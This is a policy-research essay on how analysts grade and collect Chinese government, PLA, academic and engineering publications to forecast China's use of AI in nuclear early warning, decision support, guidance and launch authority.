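# Using Chinese Scholarly and Military Publications to Forecast How China May Use AI in Nuclear Weapons

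## What is being forecast, and why analysts read Chinese publications for it

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and now has the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, after those of Russia and the United States. Its government publishes little about how it commands these weapons and almost nothing about whether it uses artificial intelligence (AI) in them. Foreign governments and researchers want to know because software that interprets radar signals could help start or prevent a nuclear war, depending on whether it reads them correctly. Many therefore look for signs of what China will do in the journal articles, military newspapers, military academy textbooks and engineering papers that Chinese scholars, officers and engineers write.

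### The force and its command

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the Federation of American Scientists' regular count (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The US Department of Defense expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Both figures involve a good deal of guesswork. Kristensen and colleagues get above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos that China is still filling. They also think that China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, whereas the United States and Russia keep many mounted and ready.

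Since 1964 China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, a policy known as no first use. Such a pledge makes sense only for a state with a second-strike capability, which means that enough of its weapons would survive a nuclear attack to hit back. China has traditionally relied on hiding, moving and hardening its missiles so that it could retaliate hours or even days after a strike.

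A faster option is for the leadership to order retaliation when satellites and radars detect incoming missiles, before they land. Chinese military writers call this early warning counterstrike, and US writers call it launch on warning. The US Department of Defense reports that China is working towards it. Launching on warning need not break a no first use pledge, since the other side has already fired. If the alarm is false, though, China would be striking first. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and detection and confirmation use up part of that, so the leadership would have minutes to decide. China would also need to keep warheads mounted on its missiles, and most of them seem not to have warheads mounted now.

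Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders a launch. In China, launch authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body under Xi Jinping that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, draws on a 2024 US study of this system. According to that study, a nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. The sensors feeding the Commission are thought to include over-the-horizon radars and early warning satellites.

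Much of the interest in AI comes from how little time leaders have to check a warning of nuclear attack if they plan to launch before explosions confirm it. They will look for machines that can check faster, whereas leaders who plan to wait for the explosions have time to check by other means.

### Six uses, six forecasts

"AI in nuclear weapons" is too broad to forecast as a single development. It covers at least six uses, which different organisations would develop for different reasons, and some could be in service for years while others are never adopted.

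Sorting early warning data is the use most closely related to the problem of tempo. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars track the objects that follow, and software has to determine whether these are warheads, decoys, debris or part of a satellite launch. Machine learning is good at this kind of classification when trained on many examples. Nobody has examples of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to use data from tests and simulations. The software can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

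After the sorting, decision-support software combines reports and estimates what the attack will destroy and which Chinese launchers will survive. A human chooses the response, perhaps from options the software has proposed.

AI for guidance and penetrating defences runs on the missile itself. Onboard software can match images from the missile's seeker against stored ones, or steer a warhead around interceptors. Saalman lists the DF-26, a missile that can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and China's hypersonic glide vehicles among the systems thought to use AI for guidance and manoeuvre. For dual-capable missiles like the DF-26, forecasters must define in advance what counts as putting AI into a nuclear weapon. For example, they must decide whether an AI seeker on the conventional DF-26 counts if the nuclear version shares the airframe.

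AI can also help to protect submarines and mobile launchers, or to hunt them. A missile brigade could use it to plan routes that avoid satellite passes, and a navy could use it to detect a submarine's faint sound against the sea's background noise. Protecting its own launchers strengthens a country's second-strike capability, while hunting an opponent's supports counterforce, which means attacking the other side's nuclear forces to prevent or weaken its retaliation. Counterforce is hard to reconcile with a policy of only striking second. Both uses of AI rely on much the same methods, so an engineering paper on sonar classification can support a forecast of either use.

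Cyber defence means software that monitors the NC3 networks for intruders. It is perhaps the least controversial of the six and the hardest to observe from outside. The software is also a new target, because an attacker who can corrupt the data it learns from may be able to stop it from detecting intruders.

Delegated launch authority would let a machine fire nuclear weapons without a human decision, for instance if it determined that an attack had killed the leadership. This is what most people think of when they hear "AI" and "nuclear" together.

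A promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons rules out this delegated launch authority but still allows the other five uses. Suppose a warning system reports forty incoming warheads with high confidence, a decision-support program recommends immediate launch, and a leader with six minutes left agrees. The promise has been kept because a human made the decision, even though all of the leader's information came from software. The United States made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. As Saalman notes, it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording also covers the warning stage, where it requires human involvement but does not forbid the software.

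The phrase "human control" can mean different things. Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), an Indian analysis, predicts that Beijing will take it to mean that a person watches and can intervene, not that a person approves each action. The analysis concerns conventional weapons such as drone swarms, so it applies only loosely to nuclear launch. For Jiang (2025), a Fudan University scholar writing in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, the aim of human control is to stop "other people or machines" from taking unauthorised decisions, so that the national leadership keeps absolute control. Software that helped Beijing check or bypass its own officers would fit that idea of human control quite well.

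### The official record

China's early official documents on AI barely mention its use in nuclear weapons. Saalman found one nuclear reference in the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, and it concerns the security of nuclear power.

China put forward its first position paper on regulating military uses of AI in December 2021. Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, submitted it in Geneva to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021) reported that it was also the first proposal of its kind under that convention. The opening lines of the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) name "strategic security" among the areas of concern, a term that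 in Chinese usage normally includes nuclear deterrence. The paper commits to human control of "relevant weapon systems" but does not list which systems are relevant.

In November 2024 Xi and the US president, Joe Biden, went further by jointly affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no definitions or means of verification, but it explicitly mentions nuclear weapons and has the backing of China's leader. In the same period, China declined to endorse the broader declarations of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which 63 countries backed in 2024.

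A year later, China's State Council Information Office issued *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the country's first white paper on arms control in twenty years. It is authoritative in the strict sense because it gives the state's position, not an individual author's. One chapter covers emerging fields, including AI. The paper repeats the no first use pledge and lists capabilities the nuclear force should have, including "strategic early warning", "missile penetration" and "rapid response", all of which AI could help with. Saalman points out that when the paper discusses human control, it returns to the phrase "relevant weapon systems" and does not name nuclear ones.

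Saalman takes this as a sign that China's posture is open to ambiguity and change. But China wrote the 2021 and 2025 texts alone and for a worldwide audience, while it negotiated the 2024 sentence with Washington. Officials drafting a white paper may simply have returned to their usual wording without meaning to withdraw anything. The wording can't show which explanation is right, so a forecaster should give it only a little weight.

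Since then, Chinese leaders have spoken about human control of AI several times, always in general terms. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi told President Trump that "AI must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). His remarks on AI in that account do not mention military or nuclear use. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides, but the quoted sentences do not define an incident.

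The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but their governments' accounts of the meeting differ. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all major military operations, but weaker because a person can be involved in a decision without making it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military use. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in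 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

On the same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed to a joint declaration on peace. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they do not mention AI. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Beijing thus addressed nuclear risk in one document and human control of AI in another, and the 2024 sentence is still the only one in this sequence that links the two.

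### The case for reading publications

The official record is thin, so analysts need other sources, and those are poor. China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. Rust (2025) argues in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that detailed openness about the arsenal was never likely. Kristensen and colleagues get around the secrecy largely with commercial satellite images, which work well for silos, bases and submarines but not for software. A radar station looks the same from orbit whether officers or a trained network sort its returns.

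Foreign intelligence estimates fill some of the gap, but US agencies rarely publish the evidence behind them, and Kristensen and colleagues warn of a habit of worst-case thinking. Even projections of warhead numbers, which are simpler to forecast than AI use, have been much too high. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s. Chinese publications can therefore be a useful addition even if they aren't very good evidence.

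There is also reason to think these publications are informative because of who writes them. Some Chinese authors advise officials, teach the officers who will run the nuclear forces, or take part in Track II dialogues, unofficial talks where experts from two countries try out ideas that their governments may later take up. The PLA's academies and research institutes help draft doctrine, and their textbooks show which ideas an institution has been willing to publish under its name. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, describes China's deterrence strategy at some length but gives few concrete details on NC3.

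Engineers need publications for degrees and promotion, and they tend to write about the problems they are paid to solve, often leaving the application vague. Saalman concludes that analysts can learn more about what AI does in nuclear-related systems from technical, media and industry reports than from official statements of posture. An author's affiliation, funding source or choice of test problem can be more informative than the paper's argument.

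Finally, some texts are signals. Beijing tightly controls what is published about its nuclear forces, so when an official newspaper runs an article on the subject, someone with the power to block it has let it through. An article of this kind written for foreign readers may be the closest China comes to announcing a position.

### The case against

There are objections to each of these reasons, and the most awkward comes from a Chinese scholar. Jiang writes that academics still have a limited understanding of how far various countries have applied AI militarily. Foreign analysts turn to Chinese journals because of secrecy, but the civilians who write in those journals are restricted by it too. Most people who know what systems a Chinese command post uses cannot publish, so those who do publish are often reasoning from general principles or American sources.

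Chinese technical journals follow US military AI closely, so a Chinese article on AI in nuclear command may describe what its author thinks the Pentagon is doing rather than what China plans. Kristensen and colleagues describe an echo chamber in which reports on China's arsenal build on one another's estimates, sometimes without the reader noticing. Chinese publications can add to the echo chamber when they repeat an American claim about where nuclear AI is going. If an American analyst then cites the Chinese article as evidence of Chinese intentions, a single guess appears to have two independent sources.

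Experts close to power do not necessarily influence policy, either. Jiang gives the example of a 2021 joint report on cyber threats to nuclear command by a Shanghai institute and the Carnegie Endowment. It came from the kind of expert contact that is supposed to shape policy, but its points were not reflected in any US–Chinese policy outcome. A very small group makes China's nuclear decisions. Xi has also purged senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, so an analyst who had worked out what those commanders believed may have been studying people who no longer had any say. Military textbooks describe what a future war might demand, mixing doctrine with aspirations.

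Most methods described in engineering papers never enter service anywhere. A paper on tracking missiles with a neural network may be a doctoral student's exercise on simulated data. When a project becomes serious, the authorities may classify it, and the papers stop. A falling number of articles is therefore consistent with China having either dropped an idea or adopted it.

Signals are meant to persuade, so an article that reassures foreigners about human control is evidence of what Beijing wants them to think, which may not match its plans. The literature is also large and divided enough that an analyst can find citations for almost any conclusion. Saalman, for example, reports that some Chinese experts expect AI to make deterrence more stable, while others fear it will weaken deterrence.

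These objections apply more to some of the six uses than to others. Missile guidance and submarine detection take many people years of engineering, and traces of that work get published. Officers have to learn to use decision-support systems, so some evidence of these should appear in teaching texts and newspaper reports of exercises. But a handful of leaders could order delegated launch authority in secret, and no article would have to come first. The literature is least useful for forecasting that use, so a forecaster has to rely on the 2024 promise and the character of the leadership, which Kristensen and colleagues judge unlikely to hand warheads even to its own military in normal times.

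## Judging how much weight a publication carries

A government white paper and a lecturer's essay may contain the same sentence about AI and nuclear weapons, but they are very different evidence of what China will do. Foreign specialists on the PLA have faced this problem since Chinese military publishing boomed in the 1990s and 2000s. RAND's *A Poverty of Riches* (2003) collects papers from a 2001 conference in Washington on how to research the PLA with primary sources and the internet, including a chapter by Evan Medeiros on open-source methods. Mattis (2015) recalls in *Observations on PLA Studies* that the boom gave analysts officers' biographies, unit details and write-ups of exercises. It also gave them writings that they could not take at face value.

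Analysts usually start with a text's authority. An authoritative text comes from, or is approved by, a body that makes policy or speaks for it. A non-authoritative text gives its author's own view. In *Deciphering China's Intentions* (The Asan Forum, 2019), Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University discusses both types and a "quasi-authoritative" class between them, which he takes from the analyst Michael Swaine. This class includes *People's Daily* editorials under pen names that sound like other Chinese phrases, which hint to experienced readers who is speaking.

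### Eight types of text, from most to least authoritative

Government white papers carry the most weight. The State Council Information Office issued the November 2025 paper on arms control on behalf of the whole state, so a ministry or a branch of the armed forces cannot easily contradict it in public. Foreign governments are among its intended readers. Saalman notes that the official English translation introduces a new term, "human primacy", into China's wording on military AI.

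Doctrinal textbooks come next. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*, which two PLA institutions publish in separate versions. The Academy of Military Science, which researches doctrine for the Central Military Commission, has published only three editions, in 1987, 2001 and 2013. China's National Defense University, which trains senior officers, revises its version every few years, most notably in 2020. The 2013 edition is therefore more authoritative evidence of what the PLA's strategists had agreed on, while the 2020 edition is better evidence of what senior officers have been learning since. Neither is an order or a statement of current policy. Citations of the book should give the edition, for instance when they refer to the 2013 passage on launching before an attack lands.

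*Observations on PLA Studies* describes a rule of thumb for such books from CNA, a US research organisation. Under this rule, an authoritative PLA book has an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and several departments have coordinated the text. The 2013 edition meets at least the first condition, because its listed author is the Academy's strategy research department. The previous edition names two editors, Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi, but a reading list in War on the Rocks still includes it among the essential books on the PLA, so a named editor is a reason to examine a book more closely but not enough reason to discard it.

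The most authoritative Chinese military texts are not public, so even the highest-ranked open texts carry less weight than the documents commanders work from. An article in War on the Rocks blames the PLA itself for much of foreigners' poor access to Chinese doctrine.

The *PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of China's armed forces. Its editorials come close to an institutional position, but it also runs opinion pieces, whose arguments the PLA has allowed into print but not adopted as its own position. One from July 2021, for example, warned that drone swarms could threaten China's ability to retaliate, according to *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in *China Brief*, which is published by the US research organisation the Jamestown Foundation.

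Officers and military scholars argue under their own names in military academic journals. According to China Brief, Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University wrote in *Military History* in March 2018 that long-range conventional weapons could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. Articles like this show what a military institution considers acceptable to discuss, though the author may hold a minority view.

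Engineering journals have hardly any authority on policy. They rank above civilian political journals only because some of their authors work for institutes that build military equipment. Some of their articles contain no engineering. For example, Sun (2026), *强军利器的人工智能技术* (roughly, "AI technology as a powerful tool for strengthening the military"), surveys military AI in general terms in *Techniques of Automation and Applications*. Its abstract applies Xi's remarks on AI in manufacturing to the armed forces.

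University and think-tank journals carry much of the open debate about AI and nuclear stability. *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (Jia and Wang, 2020), on how AI changes the form of war, concludes that AI will strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear stability. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding and Jiang, 2025), on US military AI and US–Chinese stability, argues that the American use of AI makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and an arms race more likely. All four authors work at universities, and neither conclusion is the government's. Because such work is hard to judge, *A Methodology for Evaluating Chinese Academic Publications* (Wuthnow, Ji and Gilroy, 2021) proposes a way to assess how relevant a Chinese scholar's publications are to policy.

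Newspaper commentary ranks lower because it is quick to write and faces no academic review. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank, wrote in the news outlet *The Paper* that AI in NC3 would raise the risk of nuclear escalation. In such cases the author's employer matters more than the outlet. An analyst can usually leave out commentary in popular papers such as the *Global Times* unless a recognised expert or a serving officer wrote it. Wuthnow makes a similar point about television. A senior officer's provocative remark in a debate programme is a clue to what people are discussing, which an analyst can try to confirm elsewhere, but it does not mean that escalation is near.

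Articles written in English for foreigners carry the least weight, since their authors may be trying to persuade the same people who read them as evidence. These articles aren't always reassuring. Cai begins *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* by suggesting that a new cold war driven by AI may already have started. But an English article that a ministry or official newspaper has deliberately placed belongs with the other official statements.

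### Why an authoritative text may reveal little

A text's authority depends on who issued or endorsed it, and is a poor guide to how much readers can learn from it. Wuthnow gives the example of Xi's 2017 report to the Party Congress, which set the armed forces the goal of becoming "world-class forces" by mid-century. Few Chinese texts have more authority, but the phrase could mean having modern equipment, being able to beat the United States in a regional war, or operating all over the world. Wuthnow thinks that officials have probably not set more precise goals in some cases for dates so far ahead, and in those cases reading the text more closely would not clarify what they plan to do.

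Leaders also have reasons to be vague. In the early 1990s, Deng Xiaoping told officials to hide China's capabilities and bide their time in foreign policy, but also to "do something", which left his successors free to choose between the two. The phrase "rapid response" in the 2025 white paper is similarly ambiguous. It might mean launching on warning, or only getting mobile missiles out of their garrisons faster.

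Authoritative statements are sometimes wrong. In 2015 Xi pledged that China would not militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite images quickly showed otherwise. Official texts also go out of date. Wuthnow points out that hardly anyone in 1975 could have predicted China's goals for 1985, because Deng changed course in 1978.

People with no authority may still have to be specific. An engineer who proposes a way to tell warheads from decoys must describe the sensor, the data and the error rate so that reviewers can judge it. Routine paperwork can be even more useful, because officials don't write it to explain strategy. Wuthnow cites John Costello and Joe McReynolds, who used bidding and tender documents to work out which organisations made up the PLA's Strategic Support Force, then responsible for space, cyber and electromagnetic warfare.

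Expert writing is most useful when leaders have not yet decided. After US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Chinese policy circles debated how much of a threat the United States posed, and the debate ended in an important strategic judgement. Someone who read only official documents might have learned the result but not the alternatives.

How much weight to give a publication's authority versus its technical detail depends on the use of AI being forecast. For delegated launch authority, who issued the publication matters most. For missile guidance or submarine detection, a paper with test data from an institute that builds seekers or sonars may be worth more than a white paper. Forecasting decision support requires both authoritative and technical sources, because engineers have to build the software and commanders have to agree to rely on it.

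### A grading procedure

A forecaster can grade a text by answering five questions, preferably before deciding whether the text supports the forecast.

1. Who issued it? The answer should be a publisher or supervising body, not the website that happens to host the file. China Brief attributes a 2020 article on AI weapons to the "Center for Canadian Studies". The article appears to be Huang (2020), in *智能武器* ("Intelligent weapons"), which came out in an academic journal. Huang is a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies and belongs to its Canadian centre, which has posted a copy.

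2. What is the author's post, and does it give access to nuclear matters? Wuthnow warns that well-informed experts are hard to tell from merely prolific ones. Notes on employers and funding help a little. A Shanghai government research programme supported Ding and Jiang's article as part of a project on AI in US nuclear weapons. That shows an official interest in what the Americans are doing, but it does not suggest that either author knows what is inside a Chinese command post.

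3. Who are the intended readers? Some Chinese books are *neibu*, meaning that only approved readers inside China should see them. In 1993 a foreign diplomat found one in a Beijing bookshop, where staff had apparently shelved it by mistake, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Eavesdropping on the Chinese Military* (1994). Its title was *Can China's Armed Forces Win the Next War?*, which is not a question that people in China usually asked in public. Restricted texts can be franker, though they may still contain only one person's opinion.

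4. Does it describe, advise or announce? An announcement commits the body that makes it. Advice shows what the author wants, and sometimes that the government has not done it yet. It can also be a safe way to praise a decision that the leadership has already taken. A description commits nobody.

5. Does it report original work or summarise foreign sources? Test data, a working prototype or first-hand knowledge of an exercise count as original. Given how closely Chinese authors follow US military AI, the footnotes are worth reading before the conclusions.

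The third question is easier to answer when the same person writes for two audiences. Ding and Jiang advise China to greatly raise its "intelligentized" (the PLA's word for using AI in weapons, command and operations) combat capabilities, promote global rules and seek cooperation with Washington. The second author, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, later wrote for foreign readers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Fudan's introduction to Jiang (2026), in *What is nuclear order?*, describes the article as a search for ways China and the United States can build strategic stability together. The subjects and dates differ, so the change of emphasis is only suggestive. The same argument published in Chinese and English would show more clearly what an author leaves out for foreigners.

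The answers should produce two grades, one for authority and one for information. The authority grade is high if a policy-making body issued or approved the text, medium if a military or party institution published a personal view, and low if a civilian author wrote it in a civilian outlet. The information grade is high if the text reports something the author had to build, measure or witness, medium if it sets out a specific mechanism or proposal that others can check, and low if it stays general or repeats foreign reports. Averaging the two grades would hide the difference between a vague white paper and a detailed laboratory paper, which support different forecasts. An unanswered question should lower the relevant grade until someone answers it.

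### Grading three texts on AI and nuclear forces

Saalman cites an article by Yang Zhirui, "A brief analysis of the application of artificial intelligence in nuclear weapons systems". The reference is puzzling, which matters because forecasters may be tempted to rely heavily on an article so close to their question. Saalman gives the journal as 科技理论与实践 (*Theory and Practice of Science and Technology*), volume 5, number 2, dated 17 December 2024, and doesn't list Yang's employer. China Brief cites an article with the same date, on AI and nuclear submarines, but calls the journal *Theory and Practice of International Relations* and identifies the author only by employer, the University of International Relations in Beijing.

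The two references are probably to the same article, because the date, the subject and half the journal's title match. The article's DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article, supports Saalman's version of the journal's name. It contains the letters "kjllysj", the initials of *keji lilun yu shijian*, the Chinese title in Saalman's reference. The Chinese for "international relations" has different initials. The DOI's last digits also fit volume 5, number 2 of 2024. China Brief may have confused the journal's name with the university's.

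A Chinese journal can have two English names without either being a mistake. China Brief cites a 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* for the view that drones cannot destroy hardened silos or cover enough ocean to find submarines. This is probably the article by Jia and Wang, whose journal's name Saalman translates as *International Political Studies*. A reader who relied only on the English names could count one article twice.

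The standing of Yang's journal is not yet known. The DOI includes what looks like an ISSN, the serial number that libraries use for periodicals, and the next step is to look it up in the international register. Until someone identifies the publisher, we have no reason to think that a ministry, a military academy or a leading university is behind the journal, or that experts review its articles. Jia and Wang's journal is easier to judge because it belongs to Peking University and the authors thank its anonymous reviewers.

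Yang's position is also uncertain. Yang is probably at the University of International Relations, but neither reference gives a post, so Yang could be a professor who advises officials or a master's student. China Brief cites the article for one point, that researchers are studying how AI could affect the survival of missile submarines because China has fewer and worse ones than other nuclear powers. Someone could reasonably have this worry without inside knowledge.

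The *PLA Daily* piece of 20 July 2021 is more specific. As China Brief describes it, drone swarms could get through layered air defences and strike first at missiles, NC3 and early warning systems. The piece also warns of data poisoning, where an opponent deliberately shows or hides information so that an AI model draws the wrong conclusion. But China Brief's footnote to the passage on swarms cites a different text, a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in *Foreign Affairs Review*. The phrase "unilaterally assured destruction" might come from either text, so a forecaster should check both before attributing it to *PLA Daily*.

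The third text, a paper by analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, appeared in *Information Security and Communications Privacy* in October 2021. They argue that AI could speed up cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems so much that the victim would have little time to detect the attack or work out who was behind it. This would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially in a country that plans to launch on warning. The argument is clear enough for others to test, but it applies to any such country, so readers cannot infer China's own posture from it.

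| | Yang, December 2024 | *PLA Daily*, July 2021 | Defense Technology paper, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Journal with no identified publisher | The PLA's official newspaper | Specialist information-security journal |
| Author | Probably at a civilian university, post unknown | Opinion writer, unnamed in China Brief | Analysts at a PLA university |
| Likely readers | Chinese academics and students | Officers and soldiers | Security specialists |
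| Purpose | Describes | Describes a threat | Describes a threat |
| Original work | No sign of any | No sign of any | Reasoned argument, no sign of tests |
| Authority | Low | Medium | Low to medium |
| Information | Low | Medium, if the quotations are from the newspaper | Medium |

All three entries rely partly on an article in China Brief, a secondary source that also needs grading. The Jamestown Foundation's reprint identifies the author, Alex Lewis Richter, as a student at the University of California, Berkeley. The article is a useful guide to a scattered literature, and Richter cautions that such analysis has limited predictive power. But it sometimes attributes a view to "experts" when its reference cites only one text, as it does with Huang's. A forecaster who took the plural literally would overestimate how many people in China hold that view.

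The *PLA Daily* piece deserves the most weight of the three in forecasting which threats the PLA will prepare its nuclear forces against, because military editors chose to put the argument in front of the armed forces. The Defense Technology paper is more useful for forecasting AI in cyber defence, although the university's name does not show whether its authors build such systems or only write about them. For now, Yang's article should change either forecast very little. Its footnotes may be the most valuable part, since they would show whether Yang relied on Chinese or American technical papers.

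## Finding, collecting and translating the texts

Most claims about Chinese thinking on nuclear AI are generalisations about many texts, for example that PLA authors favour something, worry about it or never mention it. A few well-graded articles can't support such a claim, because readers can't know what the analyst left out. Supporting it requires a corpus, a collection of texts chosen by a stated rule so that another person could assemble it again.

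### Building a corpus

The search starts with a specific forecasting question, which determines whose writing is relevant. For "Will China use machine learning to sort early warning data by 2035?", the relevant writers are engineers who work on radar and infrared signals, and officers who would have to trust the results. Essays on US–Chinese stability are less relevant. A broader question, such as "What does China think about AI and nuclear weapons?", is too vague to guide a search.

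The next step is to list the journals to search. Strategy, military and engineering journals tend to cover different subjects, so leaving out one type can make a subject seem neglected when the omitted journals cover it. Journals with similar names are also easy to confuse. For example, 国防科技 (*National Defense Technology*) and 国防科技大学学报 (*Journal of National University of Defense Technology*) are separate journals. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew more articles from the first than from any other journal. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues 2026), by a RAND team, includes the second on its journal list but not the first.

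The usual place to search is the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database with an estimated 90 per cent or more of the scholarly publications that appear in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). The search terms have to be in Chinese. For AI in nuclear forces, a first list might look like this:

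| Term | Meaning | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能 | artificial intelligence | Engineers often name the method instead |
| 机器学习, 深度学习 | machine learning, deep learning | For engineering papers |
| 智能化 | intelligentization | Common in civilian industry too, so pair it with a military word |
| 核武器, 核威慑 | nuclear weapons, nuclear deterrence | Mostly finds strategy articles |
| 战略稳定 | strategic stability | Mostly finds civilian scholars |
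| 核指挥控制, 核指控 | nuclear command and control | Full and shortened forms, so search for both |
| 预警反击 | early warning counterstrike | Specific to launching before impact |
| 导弹预警, 目标识别 | missile warning, target recognition | Finds engineers who never mention nuclear weapons |

The last row is easy to forget, but an engineer who trains a network to tell warheads from decoys may never write the word "nuclear". The character 核 ("nuclear") is a poor search term on its own because it also appears in 核心 ("core"), a common word in papers about technology.

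A small choice in search terms can exclude the articles a forecaster wants. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, collected every CNKI article with both 智能 ("intelligent", also part of the term for AI) and 军事 ("military") in its title. Anyone with access to CNKI can repeat that search, but it would miss 人工智能技术对核武器的影响 ("The impact of AI technology on nuclear weapons"), which a missile journal published in 2020, because the title doesn't contain 军事. This isn't a fault in a study of military AI in general, but a forecaster who reused its corpus would lose some of the most relevant texts.

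Bresnick searched titles and abstracts for pairs of terms, such as 战略稳定 ("strategic stability") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). His printed list gives 威慑 ("deterrence") as the Chinese for both "deterrence" and "nuclear weapons", which may be only a printing error. If he ran the search as printed, the pair 武器 ("weapon") with 人工智能 would probably still have found many of the articles on nuclear weapons and AI, because 核武器 ("nuclear weapons") contains 武器. But no pair on the list joins "weapon" with "machine learning", so the search could have missed papers on nuclear weapons and machine learning. Researchers can avoid this problem by copying the search strings from the database into the published method.

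Analysts should also choose the publication period before they start reading, so that they don't later extend it to include a striking article. They should record the search date too. Bresnick did both, covering 2020 to 2022 and capturing the results on 30 March 2023.

Finally, the analyst should record what was left out and why. Bresnick's search returned many irrelevant articles, so he read every title and abstract, then read the 130 relevant articles in full. He concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Because he reports both numbers, readers can calculate that these made up about 45 per cent of the relevant articles. His account of the method does not say how many articles the search first returned, so readers cannot tell from it how many he discarded by judgement.

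### Hand-picked and systematic collections

The European Leadership Network, a think tank, commissioned an annotated bibliography by Su and Yuan (2023), *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. Each Chinese view is stated and then followed by one or more quotations, in English and in the original. Someone new to the subject can find the main arguments in an afternoon, and a reader of Chinese can check each translation. The bibliography is also a good source of search terms. For example, one of its quotations contains 核指控, the shortened form in the table above.

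Su and Yuan chose their quotations to illustrate views, so counting them would not show how common each view is. Five quotations in favour of AI in early warning and one against would not mean that five times as many Chinese experts favour it as oppose it.

A systematic sample lets researchers count articles by year and by author affiliation. The Lancaster study collected 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling over 800,000 characters. The annual totals show one article in 1988, minimal interest until 2015 and rapid growth after that. Bresnick could identify who was worried about the obstacles. Of his 59 articles, 20 were by people at PLA institutions, 16 by people in the defence industry and 12 by academics at civilian universities. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

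Even a complete search produces a slanted set of texts, because people who choose to write about military AI usually believe in it. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* acknowledges this bias in its own sample, in which few authors urge caution.

| Study | Selection rule | Texts | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Yuan | Authors' own choice | Quotations from work up to 2023 | Finding arguments, authors and search terms |
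| Bresnick | Paired terms in titles and abstracts | 130 articles, 59 studied closely, 2020–2022 | Showing what Chinese experts think is going wrong |
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | Two terms in the title | 140 articles, 1988–2022 | Following the volume and vocabulary of the debate |
| Wang and colleagues | A growing list of journals, plus news searches | More than 100 items, January 2024 to July 2025 | Showing what PLA researchers work on |

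A forecaster will usually want a bibliography first, to learn the vocabulary, and then a systematic sample to test the impressions it leaves.

### RAND's review of PLA writing

The RAND review, published in March 2026, is the most recent of the four. Wang and colleagues covered texts from January 2024 onward because earlier RAND research had covered the years before. They chose the 16 journals by snowballing, starting with a few and adding others as their reading led to them. Some of the journals belong to PLA institutions, such as the *Journal of Air Force Engineering University*. Others, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, are important in Chinese AI research or the defence industry and often publish PLA authors. The team also read everything by the faculty of one AI college at the National University of Defense Technology, and searched *PLA Daily*, China Central Television and other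 news media by keyword.

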